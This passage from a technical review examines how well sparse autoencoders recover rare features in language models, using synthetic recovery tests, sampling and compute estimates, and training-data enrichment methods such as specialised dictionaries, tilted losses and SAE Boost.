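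All three predictions assume that the hit-rate curve keeps its shape. The Claude curves roughly kept theirs across an 11-fold range of alive latents, so extrapolating two- or threefold is reasonable for one-word names in the same model. A tenfold extrapolation is more of a hypothesis, because the stitching evidence that larger dictionaries keep discovering new features only goes up to 49,152 latents. The Claude curves also describe the middle of the hit-rate range better than the top, where a small increase in absorption or miscounted names could keep the hit rate below 95% at every frequency.

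The Gemma dictionaries that would suit a repeat of the Claude measurement could also test whether the limit can be extrapolated to a larger dictionary. The public ones range from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents, a factor of 64. If nearly all latents are alive, the 50% point predicted for the widest dictionary would differ eightfold between exponents of 1 and 1.5. Researchers could measure the narrower dictionaries, record a prediction for the widest and then check it. An exponent near 1 would be consistent with both regimes, so they would also need to count how many of the additional latents are novel at each width.

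## Checking the limit on data whose features are known

Laboratories check a test by spiking a sample with a known amount of the analyte, so they know that a negative result is a miss. Researchers can check a dictionary in a similar way with synthetic activations. They choose a set of feature directions and a frequency for each, add up random selections of them to make many vectors, and train a dictionary on those vectors. They know every feature is in the data, so any feature without a matching latent is a miss.

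### Recovery of 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues ran the synthetic test with the widest range of frequencies, alongside their frozen-random baselines. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features. Each feature appeared independently of the others, with a frequency between one vector in 16 ($10^{-1.2}$) and one in 316,000 ($10^{-5.5}$). They spread the frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold range of frequency contained about 740 features. About 20 features were active on an average vector.

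The dictionaries had 3,200 latents and an active budget of 20, which matches the data exactly. Korznikov and colleagues compared four designs:

- TopK keeps the 20 largest latents on each vector.
- BatchTopK applies the budget to a whole batch, so some vectors can use more latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, below which the latent stays silent.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first few latents must also reconstruct the data without the rest.

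They scored each feature by its cosine similarity with the closest latent's direction. Chance matches are very unlikely even in 100 dimensions, because the probability that any of 3,200 random latents would reach a similarity of 0.8 with any of the features is below one in a million.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Matryoshka recovered slightly more features of medium frequency than the others, but missed some of the most frequent ones.

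We can compare these results with the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet, which puts the 50% point at one over the number of alive latents. The comparison below assumes a clean cut, meaning that a dictionary recovers every feature above some frequency and none below it. With a cut at one in 3,200, the share recovered would be

$$\frac{\log_{10} 3200 - 1.2}{5.5 - 1.2} = \frac{2.3}{4.3} \approx 54\%$$

The same calculation in reverse converts each measured share into a cutoff.

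| | Features recovered | Implied cutoff | Relative to 1 in 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from Claude | 54% | 1 in 3,200 | 1 |
| TopK | 43% | 1 in 1,120 | 3 times as frequent |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7% to 9% | 1 in 32 to 1 in 39 | 80 to 100 times as frequent |

TopK comes fairly close to the rule and would match it exactly if only 1,120 of its latents were alive. Dead latents are unlikely to explain why the other three designs don't match, because those designs would need to have fewer than 40 live latents.

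If the hit rate rose gradually but symmetrically on the logarithmic scale, these estimates would change very little, so one in 1,120 is also an estimate of the frequency at which TopK's hit rate reaches 50%. With the slope of 1 used earlier as an example for Claude, the hit rate would reach 95% at about one in 59. The data has enough features at each frequency to measure the 95% point directly, but Korznikov and colleagues report only the overall shares.

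The dictionary had one latent for every feature, so under the allocation model an ideal dictionary would have recovered them all. The misses occurred because training failed to find that dictionary, not because there were too few latents.

### Failures on equally common features

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test with every feature occurring on one vector in 160. That is 20 times the frequency at which the rule predicts a 50% hit rate, so a dictionary should find nearly all of the features. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200 features, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although these three dictionaries each explained about 67% of the variance.

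Crowding is a more likely cause than rarity, which can't be the cause because all features were equally rare. An active feature adds about 1 to the vector's component along its own direction. It also contributes along other features' directions, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions overlap. Along any one feature's direction, the combined contribution from the other active features has a standard deviation of about 0.5. On a typical vector, dozens of inactive features therefore look at least as strong as one of the 20 active ones.

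Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every vector, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. They also call its lead an artifact of the simple setup, because on real activations TopK's frozen-random versions came close to the trained one, as they did for the other designs. That comparison is weak evidence about recovery, because its benchmarks are insensitive to how well a dictionary recovers features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested 35 dictionaries on synthetic data with known features. A classifier given 16 latents detected individual features with over 99% accuracy for almost every dictionary, even though the average similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TopK could therefore be better at recovering features in real models without these benchmarks showing it.

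Two dictionaries of the same width can have very different detection limits, so a limit measured for one training method should not be applied to another.

### Good reconstruction with poor recovery

In the data with varied frequencies, features rarer than one in 3,200 make up 46% of the list but account for 0.5% of all feature occurrences. A dictionary could have no latents for these rare features and still explain about 99.5% of the variance, if it represented every other feature perfectly.

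A dictionary can also reconstruct its data almost perfectly while recovering hardly any of the features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) tested the design with a ReLU encoder and a sparsity penalty, which is close to the one used for Claude. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions. Most features occurred on one vector in 32, but some were nested, occurring only together with a "parent" feature and on one vector in 1,024. Plascencia trained 200 dictionaries, 20 for each of ten combinations of nesting, penalty strength and width.

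None of the 200 dictionaries recovered all 256 features. A feature counted as matched if it had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The best of the ten combinations matched only 3.6% of the features on average. The reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the signal.

The number of active latents explains how both can be true. An average vector had between 4 and 8 active features, but the dictionaries used about 75 to 123 latents to reconstruct it. The space has only 64 dimensions, and 64 directions are generally enough to build any vector in it, whether or not they match the features. Some of these activations may be negligible, because Plascencia counted any latent above $10^{-8}$ as active. Still, these dictionaries were not sparse in practice, and a TopK dictionary limited to eight active latents could not have reconstructed the data this way.

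The failure was also only partial, because the latents had learned something about the features. The median feature's closest latent had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the combination, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. With a threshold of 0.90 instead of 0.95, the best combination matched 34 of the 256 features, or 13%.

Training one combination for twice as many updates raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Switching to the small random batches that researchers normally use gave a similar result 64 times faster. Plascencia then trained 3,300 more dictionaries with small batches, covering all 165 planned combinations, and again none recovered every feature. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents had the largest effect, raising the matched share from 0.1% to 3.6%.

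These results are weak evidence about the effect of rarity itself. The nested features were also the rarer ones, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Matching failed even when no features were nested and all were equally frequent, although Plascencia tested that case only at the strongest penalty in the main experiment, where similarity was poor throughout.

A theoretical result helps to explain why both studies found such poor recovery. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that a good enough dictionary recovers the most prevalent features first and extends to rarer ones as it grows. The proof has several conditions:

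- Every activation is a combination of a small number of features.
- The dictionary's active budget matches that number.
- The reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible for a dictionary of that size.
- No two features always occur together. A separate version of the theorem covers parent features and their children.

The dictionaries in both experiments don't meet these conditions. Korznikov's dictionaries had the right budget but left about 29% of the variance unexplained, whereas a correct dictionary would have left very little. Plascencia's had a very low error but used far too many latents. The theorem describes near-optimal dictionaries, and these experiments suggest that ordinary training often doesn't produce them.

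Peng and colleagues also found signs of the predicted order in real models. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that convert texts into vectors for search and comparison. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries. We would expect this if larger dictionaries kept the common features and added rarer ones, but a latent that recurs across dictionaries is not necessarily a feature of the model.

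### Training methods compared on rare features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic dataset for comparing training methods. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features are arranged in trees, where a feature such as "golden retriever" can occur only when its parent "dog" does. Features with the same parent cannot occur together, so a vector cannot contain both "dog" and "bird" if they share the parent "animal".

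They recommend training dictionaries with 4,096 latents, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features.

These scores don't give a hit rate. The $F_1$ of 0.88 is an average over latents, each compared with its closest feature, so a feature without a latent doesn't lower it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same dataset and assumes that a dictionary with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. This implies a sharp frequency cutoff, which fitted TopK much better than the other designs in Korznikov's test.

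Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the features' firing probabilities. Matryoshka still matched the features best, while Matching Pursuit, which picks its latents one at a time, still gave the best reconstruction. Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance as they reduced the number of dimensions and the features overlapped more, although its latents matched the features less well.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. Matryoshka had the lowest average similarity to the true features, at 0.38 with a budget of 100, and TopK had the highest, at 0.83. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but the two studies still disagree on whether Matryoshka beats BatchTopK and JumpReLU. This may be partly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso paired latents and features one to one, while Korznikov and colleagues used the closest match.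 Until the difference is explained, neither ranking can be safely used to choose a dictionary to search for rare features.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) proposes a method called BeFOND that is meant to improve learning of rare features. Suppose a feature occurs on a share $\rho$ of vectors and a latent already fires on it, but the latent's direction is slightly wrong. Ordinary gradient descent corrects the direction only on vectors that contain the feature. After training time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$, the share of the error that remains is

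$$e^{-\eta \rho t}$$

A feature that is 1,000 times rarer therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn equally well. BeFOND rescales each update to compensate for the latent's rarity, so under ideal conditions the remaining error is $e^{-\eta t}$ at any frequency. If 16,384 features follow Zipf's law, ordinary gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long on the slowest direction as on the fastest. Adam, the optimiser that many SAEs use, already adjusts its step sizes, but by the paper's calculation the slowest direction still takes at least 128 times as long as the fastest.

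The proof treats the latents' activations as fixed and assumes that the method correctly estimates how often each latent fires and how often latents fire together. It describes how quickly a latent's direction improves once the latent fires on the right vectors, but not how a latent starts firing on a rare feature.

BeFOND also replaces the usual encoder with an iterative calculation, in which a latent that already accounts for part of a vector makes similar latents less active. This addresses the crowding problem directly, but makes the method slower to run.

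The paper compared the methods on SynthSAEBench with 16,384 latents, as many as there are features. BeFOND scored highest on matching the features' directions, on average $F_1$, and on $F_1$ for the rarest quarter of features, averaged over three training runs. Its listed baselines include BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, but not TopK, which did best in Korznikov's tests.

The rarest features in the benchmark occur on about one vector in 2,000, which is almost 6,000 times the frequency at the 50% point of the largest Claude dictionary. With 16,384 latents, the rule would put the 50% point at one in 16,384, and even the rarest benchmark features are about eight times more frequent than that. BeFOND is better at detecting features that a dictionary of this size should already cover, but the result doesn't show that it lowers the detection limit.

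On Gemma 2 2B, BeFOND dictionaries with 524,288 latents also scored higher on benchmarks. A single latent classified texts with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for Matryoshka. The researchers did not choose these tasks to test rare concepts, so the improvement may come entirely from common ones.

### How far the results apply to language models

The table compares the synthetic tests on two properties that affect recovery. The number of active features per dimension roughly measures crowding. The last column is each feature's frequency times the number of latents, so a value of 1 corresponds to the rule's 50% point if all latents are alive.

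| Test | Latents | Active features per dimension | Frequency × latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 features, varied frequencies | 3,200 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 200 |
| 3,200 features, equal frequencies | 3,200 | 0.20 | 20 |
| SynthSAEBench, recommended width | 4,096 | 0.04 | 2 to 1,600 |
| SynthSAEBench, full width | 16,384 | 0.04 | 8 to 6,600 |
| 256 features, some nested | 256 or 512 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.25 to 16 |

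Only Korznikov's test with varied frequencies extends far below 1, so the synthetic evidence about where recovery stops comes mainly from one dataset.

SynthSAEBench also shows that the rule cannot hold for every set of features. At the recommended width of 4,096 latents, all 16,384 features are more frequent than one in 4,096, so the rule predicts that the dictionary will recover more than half of them. But 4,096 latents can match at most a quarter of the features one to one. The rule can work only if the number of features above a given frequency roughly matches the number of latents available for them, as it may for Claude.

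Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, because their features fire independently, unlike real ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about their own benchmark, in which every feature is a straight direction by design. They say that a method that fails under those favourable conditions has little hope of working on a language model. Their results give some support for this, because $F_1$ fell slightly when they strengthened the correlations between features, although reconstruction improved.

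Synthetic data can be easier than real activations in one respect and harder in another. Korznikov's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B used about 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or 0.07 per dimension. If the number of active latents is a fair guide to the number of active features, the synthetic data had almost three times as many active features per dimension. Its features also overlapped much more. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is between 0.35 and 0.4. In SynthSAEBench it is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is comparable to fitting a billion features into a model the size of Gemma 2 2B. The failure of three designs on Korznikov's data may therefore reflect crowding more than their detection limits in a language model.

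Random directions may also make the task harder than in a real model, since a real model's training could arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less. Other properties of synthetic data may make the task easier, because the features have no manifolds that could take up many latents and the researcher can set the width and active budget to the correct values.

Laboratories face a similar problem when they spike pure water instead of a realistic sample, which is why the developers of the swine fever assay added pig DNA to their dilutions. Researchers could do the same for dictionaries by adding known directions to a language model's real activations at chosen frequencies, training a dictionary on the mixture, and counting how many added directions get a latent. The background would be as crowded and correlated as in the real model, and the researchers would still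 know every added feature's frequency. However, the added directions would not occur together with related concepts as natural features do, so they might be easier or harder to learn than real concepts of the same frequency.

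## Supplying enough examples of a rare concept

Researchers can generate enough synthetic vectors for even a rare feature to appear as often as a test requires, but the supply of real text is more limited. If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, it has a 61% chance of never appearing in a training set of 500 million tokens. If it never appears, a dictionary trained on that set cannot learn a latent for it at any width.

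### The minimum set by sampling

Multiplying a concept's frequency by the number of tokens gives the expected number of occurrences, $\mu$. If occurrences are independent, the Poisson distribution puts the chance of seeing none at $e^{-\mu}$. A 95% chance of seeing at least one therefore requires

$$\mu = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3.0$$

One occurrence is unlikely to be enough to learn from. A 95% chance of at least 10 occurrences requires an expected count of 15.7, and a 95% chance of at least 100 requires 117. The table converts these numbers into tokens of training text.

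| Concept frequency | At least 1 occurrence | At least 10 | At least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tokens | 3 million tokens | 16 million | 117 million |
| 1 in 100 million tokens | 300 million tokens | 1.6 billion | 11.7 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion tokens | 3 billion tokens | 16 billion | 117 billion |

A concept that occurs on average once per 100 million tokens would be expected to appear 5 times in a training run of 500 million tokens, a common size for research dictionaries. It has a 99% chance of appearing at least once, but only a 3% chance of appearing ten times or more.

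Collecting enough examples takes more text when a concept occurs in bursts. If it always occurs in bursts of ten, seeing a given number of separate bursts takes ten times as much text as the table shows.

Nobody knows how many occurrences a dictionary needs in order to learn a latent. Templeton and colleagues discuss the case where a fixed number is needed, but don't estimate that number. The threshold of 1,000 to 4,000 joint occurrences that Merullo and colleagues found applies to training the language model, not the dictionary.

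We can roughly estimate how many examples a concept needs from the rule that a dictionary's 50% point is about one over its number of alive latents. The GPT-4 dictionary with about 15 million alive latents was trained on 40 billion tokens. If the rule applied to it, its 50% point would be one in 15 million tokens, and a concept at that frequency would occur about 2,700 times in the training data. The true requirement could be much lower, because the half of these concepts without a latent might lack one only because the dictionary had too few latents.

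### The cost of a lower limit

A lower limit takes more latents as well as more text. Under the rule, the number of latents $N$ must grow in proportion to $1/f$, where $f$ is the concept frequency at the limit. If a dictionary must see each concept $m$ times, the number of training tokens $T$ is $m/f$, so it also grows in proportion to $1/f$. Templeton and colleagues note that the compute needed for training, $C$, scales with the product of the two:

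$$C \propto N \times T \propto \frac{1}{f} \times \frac{m}{f} = \frac{m}{f^2}$$

Lowering the limit tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as much compute. Moving the 50% point from one in 11.7 million tokens, the figure for the largest Claude dictionary, to one in a billion would take about 7,300 times as much. Size would also be a problem. A dictionary with a billion latents for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 numbers in each activation, would have about 8.2 trillion parameters, a thousand times as many as the model. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) says that comprehensive coverage might take more compute than current pretraining runs can provide.

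Researchers often divide compute between dictionary width and training data to minimize training loss, but that division may not give the lowest detection limit. Templeton and colleagues found that as compute increased, the optimal number of latents for training loss grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps. Larger dictionaries trained this way see less text per latent, which may have contributed to the higher share of dead latents in the wider Claude dictionaries. Fewer latents and more text might work better for finding rare concepts.

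### Training with 1% to 10% of the data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how well dictionaries work when trained on less data. They trained several types of dictionary, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000, on Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The reference runs used 500 million tokens of web text. The smaller runs used a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations from each batch of fresh text, or 5, 25 and 50 million activations in total.

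The table shows one of the Qwen3-8B dictionaries, a BatchTopK design with about 65,000 latents and an active budget of 80. "Loss recovered" is how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activation. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a vector of zeros.

| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Probing accuracy, one latent | Absorption |
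|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.984 | 0.703 | 2.6% |
| 25 million | 0.986 | 0.692 | 4.9% |
| 50 million | 0.986 | 0.692 | 5.6% |
| 500 million | 0.989 | 0.669 | 12.0% |

With 100 times as much data, reconstruction barely improved and probing accuracy fell slightly. This makes sense because the benchmark's broad concepts occur very often even in 5 million tokens. Absorption rose more than fourfold, possibly because more data lets the dictionary learn more of the specific latents that cause it, but it did not rise with data in every configuration.

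Ghosh and colleagues also checked whether the smaller runs learned the same latents as the reference. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries one to one by cosine similarity, first using the encoder directions and then the decoder directions. A latent counted as a strict match if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

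| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The individual latents were therefore still changing long after reconstruction had levelled off. Without the similarity requirement, the two pairings agreed for 67% of BatchTopK latents at 5 million tokens, but this weaker test can pair unrelated latents. In one example from the ReLU dictionaries, a latent for medical topics was paired with one that responded to mathematical expressions and code.

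Some of the agreement may also arise because both runs began from the same random values. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2,782 in each, for example), which would be very unlikely otherwise. A run with a different random start might match the reference less often, so the percentages are probably more reliable for showing the trend than as absolute rates.

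The study may also mix the effect of less data with the effect of less training. It reports using the same number of updates for every budget, but also using each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. Those statements are hard to reconcile, since 5 million activations fill about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. If the smallest run had only about 2,400 updates, it may have matched so few latents because it trained too briefly.

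### Why a match is not a detection

A dictionary from a smaller run could match every latent in the reference dictionary and still miss a rare concept, because the reference may lack a latent for that concept too. With 500 million tokens and at most 65,536 latents, the reference almost certainly has no latent for a concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens.

A smaller run might also divide a concept among its latents differently from the reference. None of those latents would match, but a search for the concept could still succeed. Ghosh and colleagues also did not break the matches down by firing rate, so the 29% could be mostly latents for common concepts.

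For these dictionaries, the number of latents limits coverage more than the amount of text does. Under the rule, the 50% point of a dictionary with 16,384 latents is one in 16,384 tokens. A concept at that frequency would occur about 305 times in 5 million tokens and 3,050 times in 50 million. Match rates at 5 million tokens could be low because a few hundred occurrences are too few to learn a latent's direction accurately. But ReLU dictionaries matched 28% with the same amount of data, so the number of occurrences needed seems to depend heavily on the training method.

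The paper also proves that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it, as the total amount of data grows. The proof assumes that there is only one best set of latents and that training finds it, but the experiments on synthetic data suggest that ordinary training often fails to find it.

### Random and diverse samples

A random 1% sample keeps the relative frequencies of concepts the same but has only 1% as many occurrences of each. Someone searching for rare concepts might prefer a sample chosen for variety. Ghosh and colleagues tested this approach with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from all those already chosen.

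The diverse samples gave worse reconstruction than random ones, with loss recovered at 5 million tokens falling from 0.984 to 0.968 for the Qwen3-8B dictionary described above. Random samples also did better on most tests that edit latents to change the model's behaviour. Explanation scores were higher with diverse samples in 79% of comparisons, but dictionaries can score well on this measure even when the language model has random weights.

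The study didn't count rare concepts in the samples, so it doesn't show whether variety helps to find them. The method strongly favoured long activation vectors. At 5 million tokens, the sampled vectors from Gemma 2 2B were on average 29% longer than those in the full data, and at 50 million they were 19% longer. A rare concept may be only one of many features active on a token, so the token's activation vector need not be unusually long or far from the others. Selecting text by subject is a more direct way to include more examples of a rare concept.

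### Concentrating the sample

Researchers can make a rare concept easier for a dictionary to detect by choosing training text in which the concept is more common. Chemists can do something similar when measuring a trace of a substance in water. They evaporate most of the water first, which lets the same instrument detect a smaller amount in the original sample.

Suppose one token in 100,000 comes from text about orchids, and the ghost orchid occurs once in a billion tokens, always in such text. It therefore occurs once in 10,000 tokens of orchid text. The rule predicts that a dictionary trained only on orchid text would have a better than even chance of covering it with about 16,000 latents. A dictionary trained on general text would need about a billion. Training only on orchid text would also reduce the number of tokens needed for 117 expected occurrences from 117 billion to 1.17 million.

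Enrichment would cut training compute by a factor of about 6 billion if the rule holds for specialised text, which nobody appears to have tested. Finding the 1.17 million tokens of orchid text still requires 117 billion tokens of general text. With enrichment, researchers only have to search that text, which takes much less compute than running the language model and training the dictionary on all of it.

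The search may also miss relevant texts. If it finds only 30% of the orchid articles, the collection contains only 30% of the available occurrences. The texts it misses probably differ from the ones it finds, because a search based on examples works best for texts that resemble those examples.

### Specialised sparse autoencoders

Muhamed and colleagues tested this approach in their physics experiment, which showed that the dictionary's own training text matters. They call the resulting dictionary a specialised sparse autoencoder and build it in three steps.

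1. They collect a small set of seed examples. For physics, this was 9,200 tokens from research papers, and for toxic language, 4,072 tokens.
2. They search a large body of general text for similar material. For physics, this gave them about 1,500 times as much text as they started with.
3. They continue training an existing general dictionary on the retrieved text, so that it keeps a starting stock of latents and adapts them to the topic.

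They compared several ways of searching. Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the seeds. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to convert texts into vectors and selects those with vectors most similar to the seeds' vectors, so it can find relevant documents that use different words. A third method, TracIn, re-ranks the results of either search by how closely each text's effect on the dictionary's training matches that of the seeds.

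Muhamed and colleagues compared the resulting dictionaries by replacing the model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measuring how well the model still predicted physics text. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, and both beat further training on general text. Re-ranking improved on dense retrieval only slightly. Keyword search did much worse on physics questions and instructions, which have a different format from the research papers.

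Training repeatedly on the seed examples themselves improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the instructions, probably because the dictionary learned the format of the papers along with the physics. A test of an enriched dictionary should therefore include texts from a different source than the seeds. Otherwise, a latent for the seeds' style could look like a latent for the concept.

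The physics run had 1,000 updates of 4,096 tokens each, or about 4.1 million tokens. A concept would have to occur about once in 35,000 tokens of the retrieved text to have 117 expected occurrences. That is rare for physics text, but the rarest terms in the field are far less common, so enrichment lowers the frequency limit set by sampling without removing it.

### A loss that favours badly reconstructed examples

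Even within physics text, the usual averaged loss favours common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a *tilted* loss, which gives more weight to examples that the dictionary reconstructs badly. If example $i$ in a batch of $n$ has an ordinary loss of $L_i$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the loss of the worst example alone. Training weights each example in proportion to $e^{tL_i}$. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1, and the one example that contains a rare concept has a loss of 5. The ordinary average gives the rare example 1% of the weight. With $t = 1$, it gets 36%, and with $t = 2$, it gets 97%. Muhamed and colleagues used values of 500 and a billion, so training concentrated almost entirely on the worst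 examples.

They again scored rare concepts using the words that each latent promotes. When they ranked words by frequency, tilted training covered a larger share of the rare ones than retrieval alone. But they scaled each dictionary's coverage to total one. A dictionary could therefore appear to do better on rare words just by covering fewer common ones, and the comparison does not give a hit rate.

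In a small experiment, Muhamed and colleagues trained dictionaries with only 64 latents on a model that writes children's stories. The tilted loss reduced the reconstruction error for rare words and the largest error overall, but slightly raised the average error. The latents trained with it also pointed in more varied directions.

Tilted training on physics text also produced latents that fired on a wider range of examples, and their explanations predicted new firings better. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as better coverage but less precise control. Broad latents could help check whether a topic is present but would be less useful for identifying one narrow concept within it. The tilt also cannot distinguish a rare concept from other causes of high loss, such as corrupted text or an unusually long activation vector.

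### The gain on Bias in Bios

The paper's most cited number comes from a different task and was obtained with the ordinary, untilted loss. The task uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by relying on gender. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

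To correct the classifier, they used SHIFT, which switches off latents that carry the unwanted signal. They compared general dictionaries with specialised ones trained on 8 million tokens retrieved using five biographies as seeds. In a harder version, they cut the dictionaries from 32,768 latents to 4,096 before the specialised training. The table shows accuracy in the worst of the four groups.

| Dictionaries used | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
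|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | not applicable |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The 12.5% improvement that Muhamed and colleagues report is in percentage points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. After they retrained the classifier, the difference shrank to half a point, but with the smaller dictionaries it remained above 30 points. This fits the idea that specialised text helps most when latents are scarce.

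The experiment is weak evidence about rare concepts. Gendered names and pronouns are among the most common words in biographies, so the task shows better separation of common concepts. Muhamed and colleagues also used gender labels from the balanced set to choose which latents to switch off. Someone who did not already know about the bias would not have those labels.

### Dictionaries for a whole field

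Other researchers train a dictionary on a single field from the start. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These explained about 15% to 20% more variance than general dictionaries of the same width. Individual latents responded to subjects such as taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

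Rare features barely affect the variance explained, so O'Neill and colleagues' results don't establish their conclusion that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn all the features needed for a field. Their medical text was also narrow, with about 94% of the examples coming from one collection of medical entrance-exam questions. A concept common in hospital notes but absent from exams might therefore still lack a latent.

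Their widest dictionaries had about a million latents but were trained on only 49 million tokens. Under the rule, such a dictionary would reach its 50% point for a concept that appears once per million tokens of medical text. That concept would be expected to occur only 47 times in the training data, so the amount of text could become the limit before the number of latents does.

Training only on one field also makes a dictionary worse at representing other subjects. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) took a general dictionary for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and trained all of its latents further on United Nations debates. The variance explained on debates rose to 0.85, but on general text it fell from 0.72 to 0.52. Some latents useful for other subjects had presumably changed or disappeared.

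Their alternative, SAE Boost, leaves the original dictionary unchanged. It trains a second dictionary with 1,024 latents to predict what the original fails to reconstruct on the new topic, then adds the two outputs. The table shows the variance explained for Qwen after training on a billion tokens from each field.

| Text | General dictionary | With 1,024 extra latents |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 |
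| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 |

On general text, the variance explained changed by less than 1%. Using all three additions at once gave a score of 0.770 on UN debates, almost the same as using the debates addition alone. The gain was largest for Russian, where the original dictionary was weakest. For a Llama dictionary that already handled Russian better, the gain was smaller, from 0.657 to 0.713.

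This approach is attractive for a safety search because adding latents for one topic does not remove the ability to find others. But 1,024 latents can add at most 1,024 single-latent concepts, and training will favour the missing concepts that contribute most to the error. A billion tokens of chemistry text may contain hundreds of examples of a rare compound, yet the compound could still lack a latent if more common concepts fill all 1,024. Koriagin and colleagues measured reconstruction and prediction, so their results don't show how many rare concepts gained a latent.

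### Mixing a topic into general text

Researchers can also add text on a topic to a general training set. Anthropic tried this after finding that its 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and drugs. The team added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training data, and the new dictionary had latents for more specific subjects, such as modifying pathogens. One of these latents became the most important for predicting harmful biology prompts.

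This is the closest published example of enrichment for a safety-relevant concept, but the report is brief and informal, and it presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting. It omits how much text the team added, how many latents appeared and whether they fired on real text as well as synthetic text. The added text could supply many examples of a subject that is rare on the web, but a latent might learn the style of the synthetic text instead of its subject.

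Mixing text on a rare topic into general text seems to be a good compromise. If the topic makes up one token in 100,000 of general text, raising its share to 10% makes its concepts 10,000 times more frequent. General text still makes up 90% of the training set, so all other concepts become only 10% less frequent. Training on the topic alone would make its concepts another ten times more frequent but would exclude everything else. A dictionary trained on the mixture still has to divide its latents between the topic and all other subjects.

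None of these enrichment studies measured hit rates at several concept frequencies, so the improvement in the detection limit is still a prediction. A direct test would choose several hundred physics terms with known frequencies and search for each one in two dictionaries of equal width, one trained on general text and one on enriched text, using the same hit rule and kind of blank for both. If enrichment works as predicted, the hit rate for the enriched dictionary should reach 95% at a much lower frequency in general text.

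### Choosing the topic in advance

Enrichment requires researchers to know which topic to enrich. This gives up part of a dictionary's main advantage over a linear probe, which is that nobody has to specify the concepts beforehand. *Position* (2025), a paper on when to use SAEs, argues that they are good at discovering unknown concepts and poor at acting on known ones. It describes a comparison on 113 text-classification tasks in which classifiers using an SAE's latents did no better than classifiers using the model's activations directly. A researcher who can name the exact concept and collect labelled examples would probably do better to train a probe.

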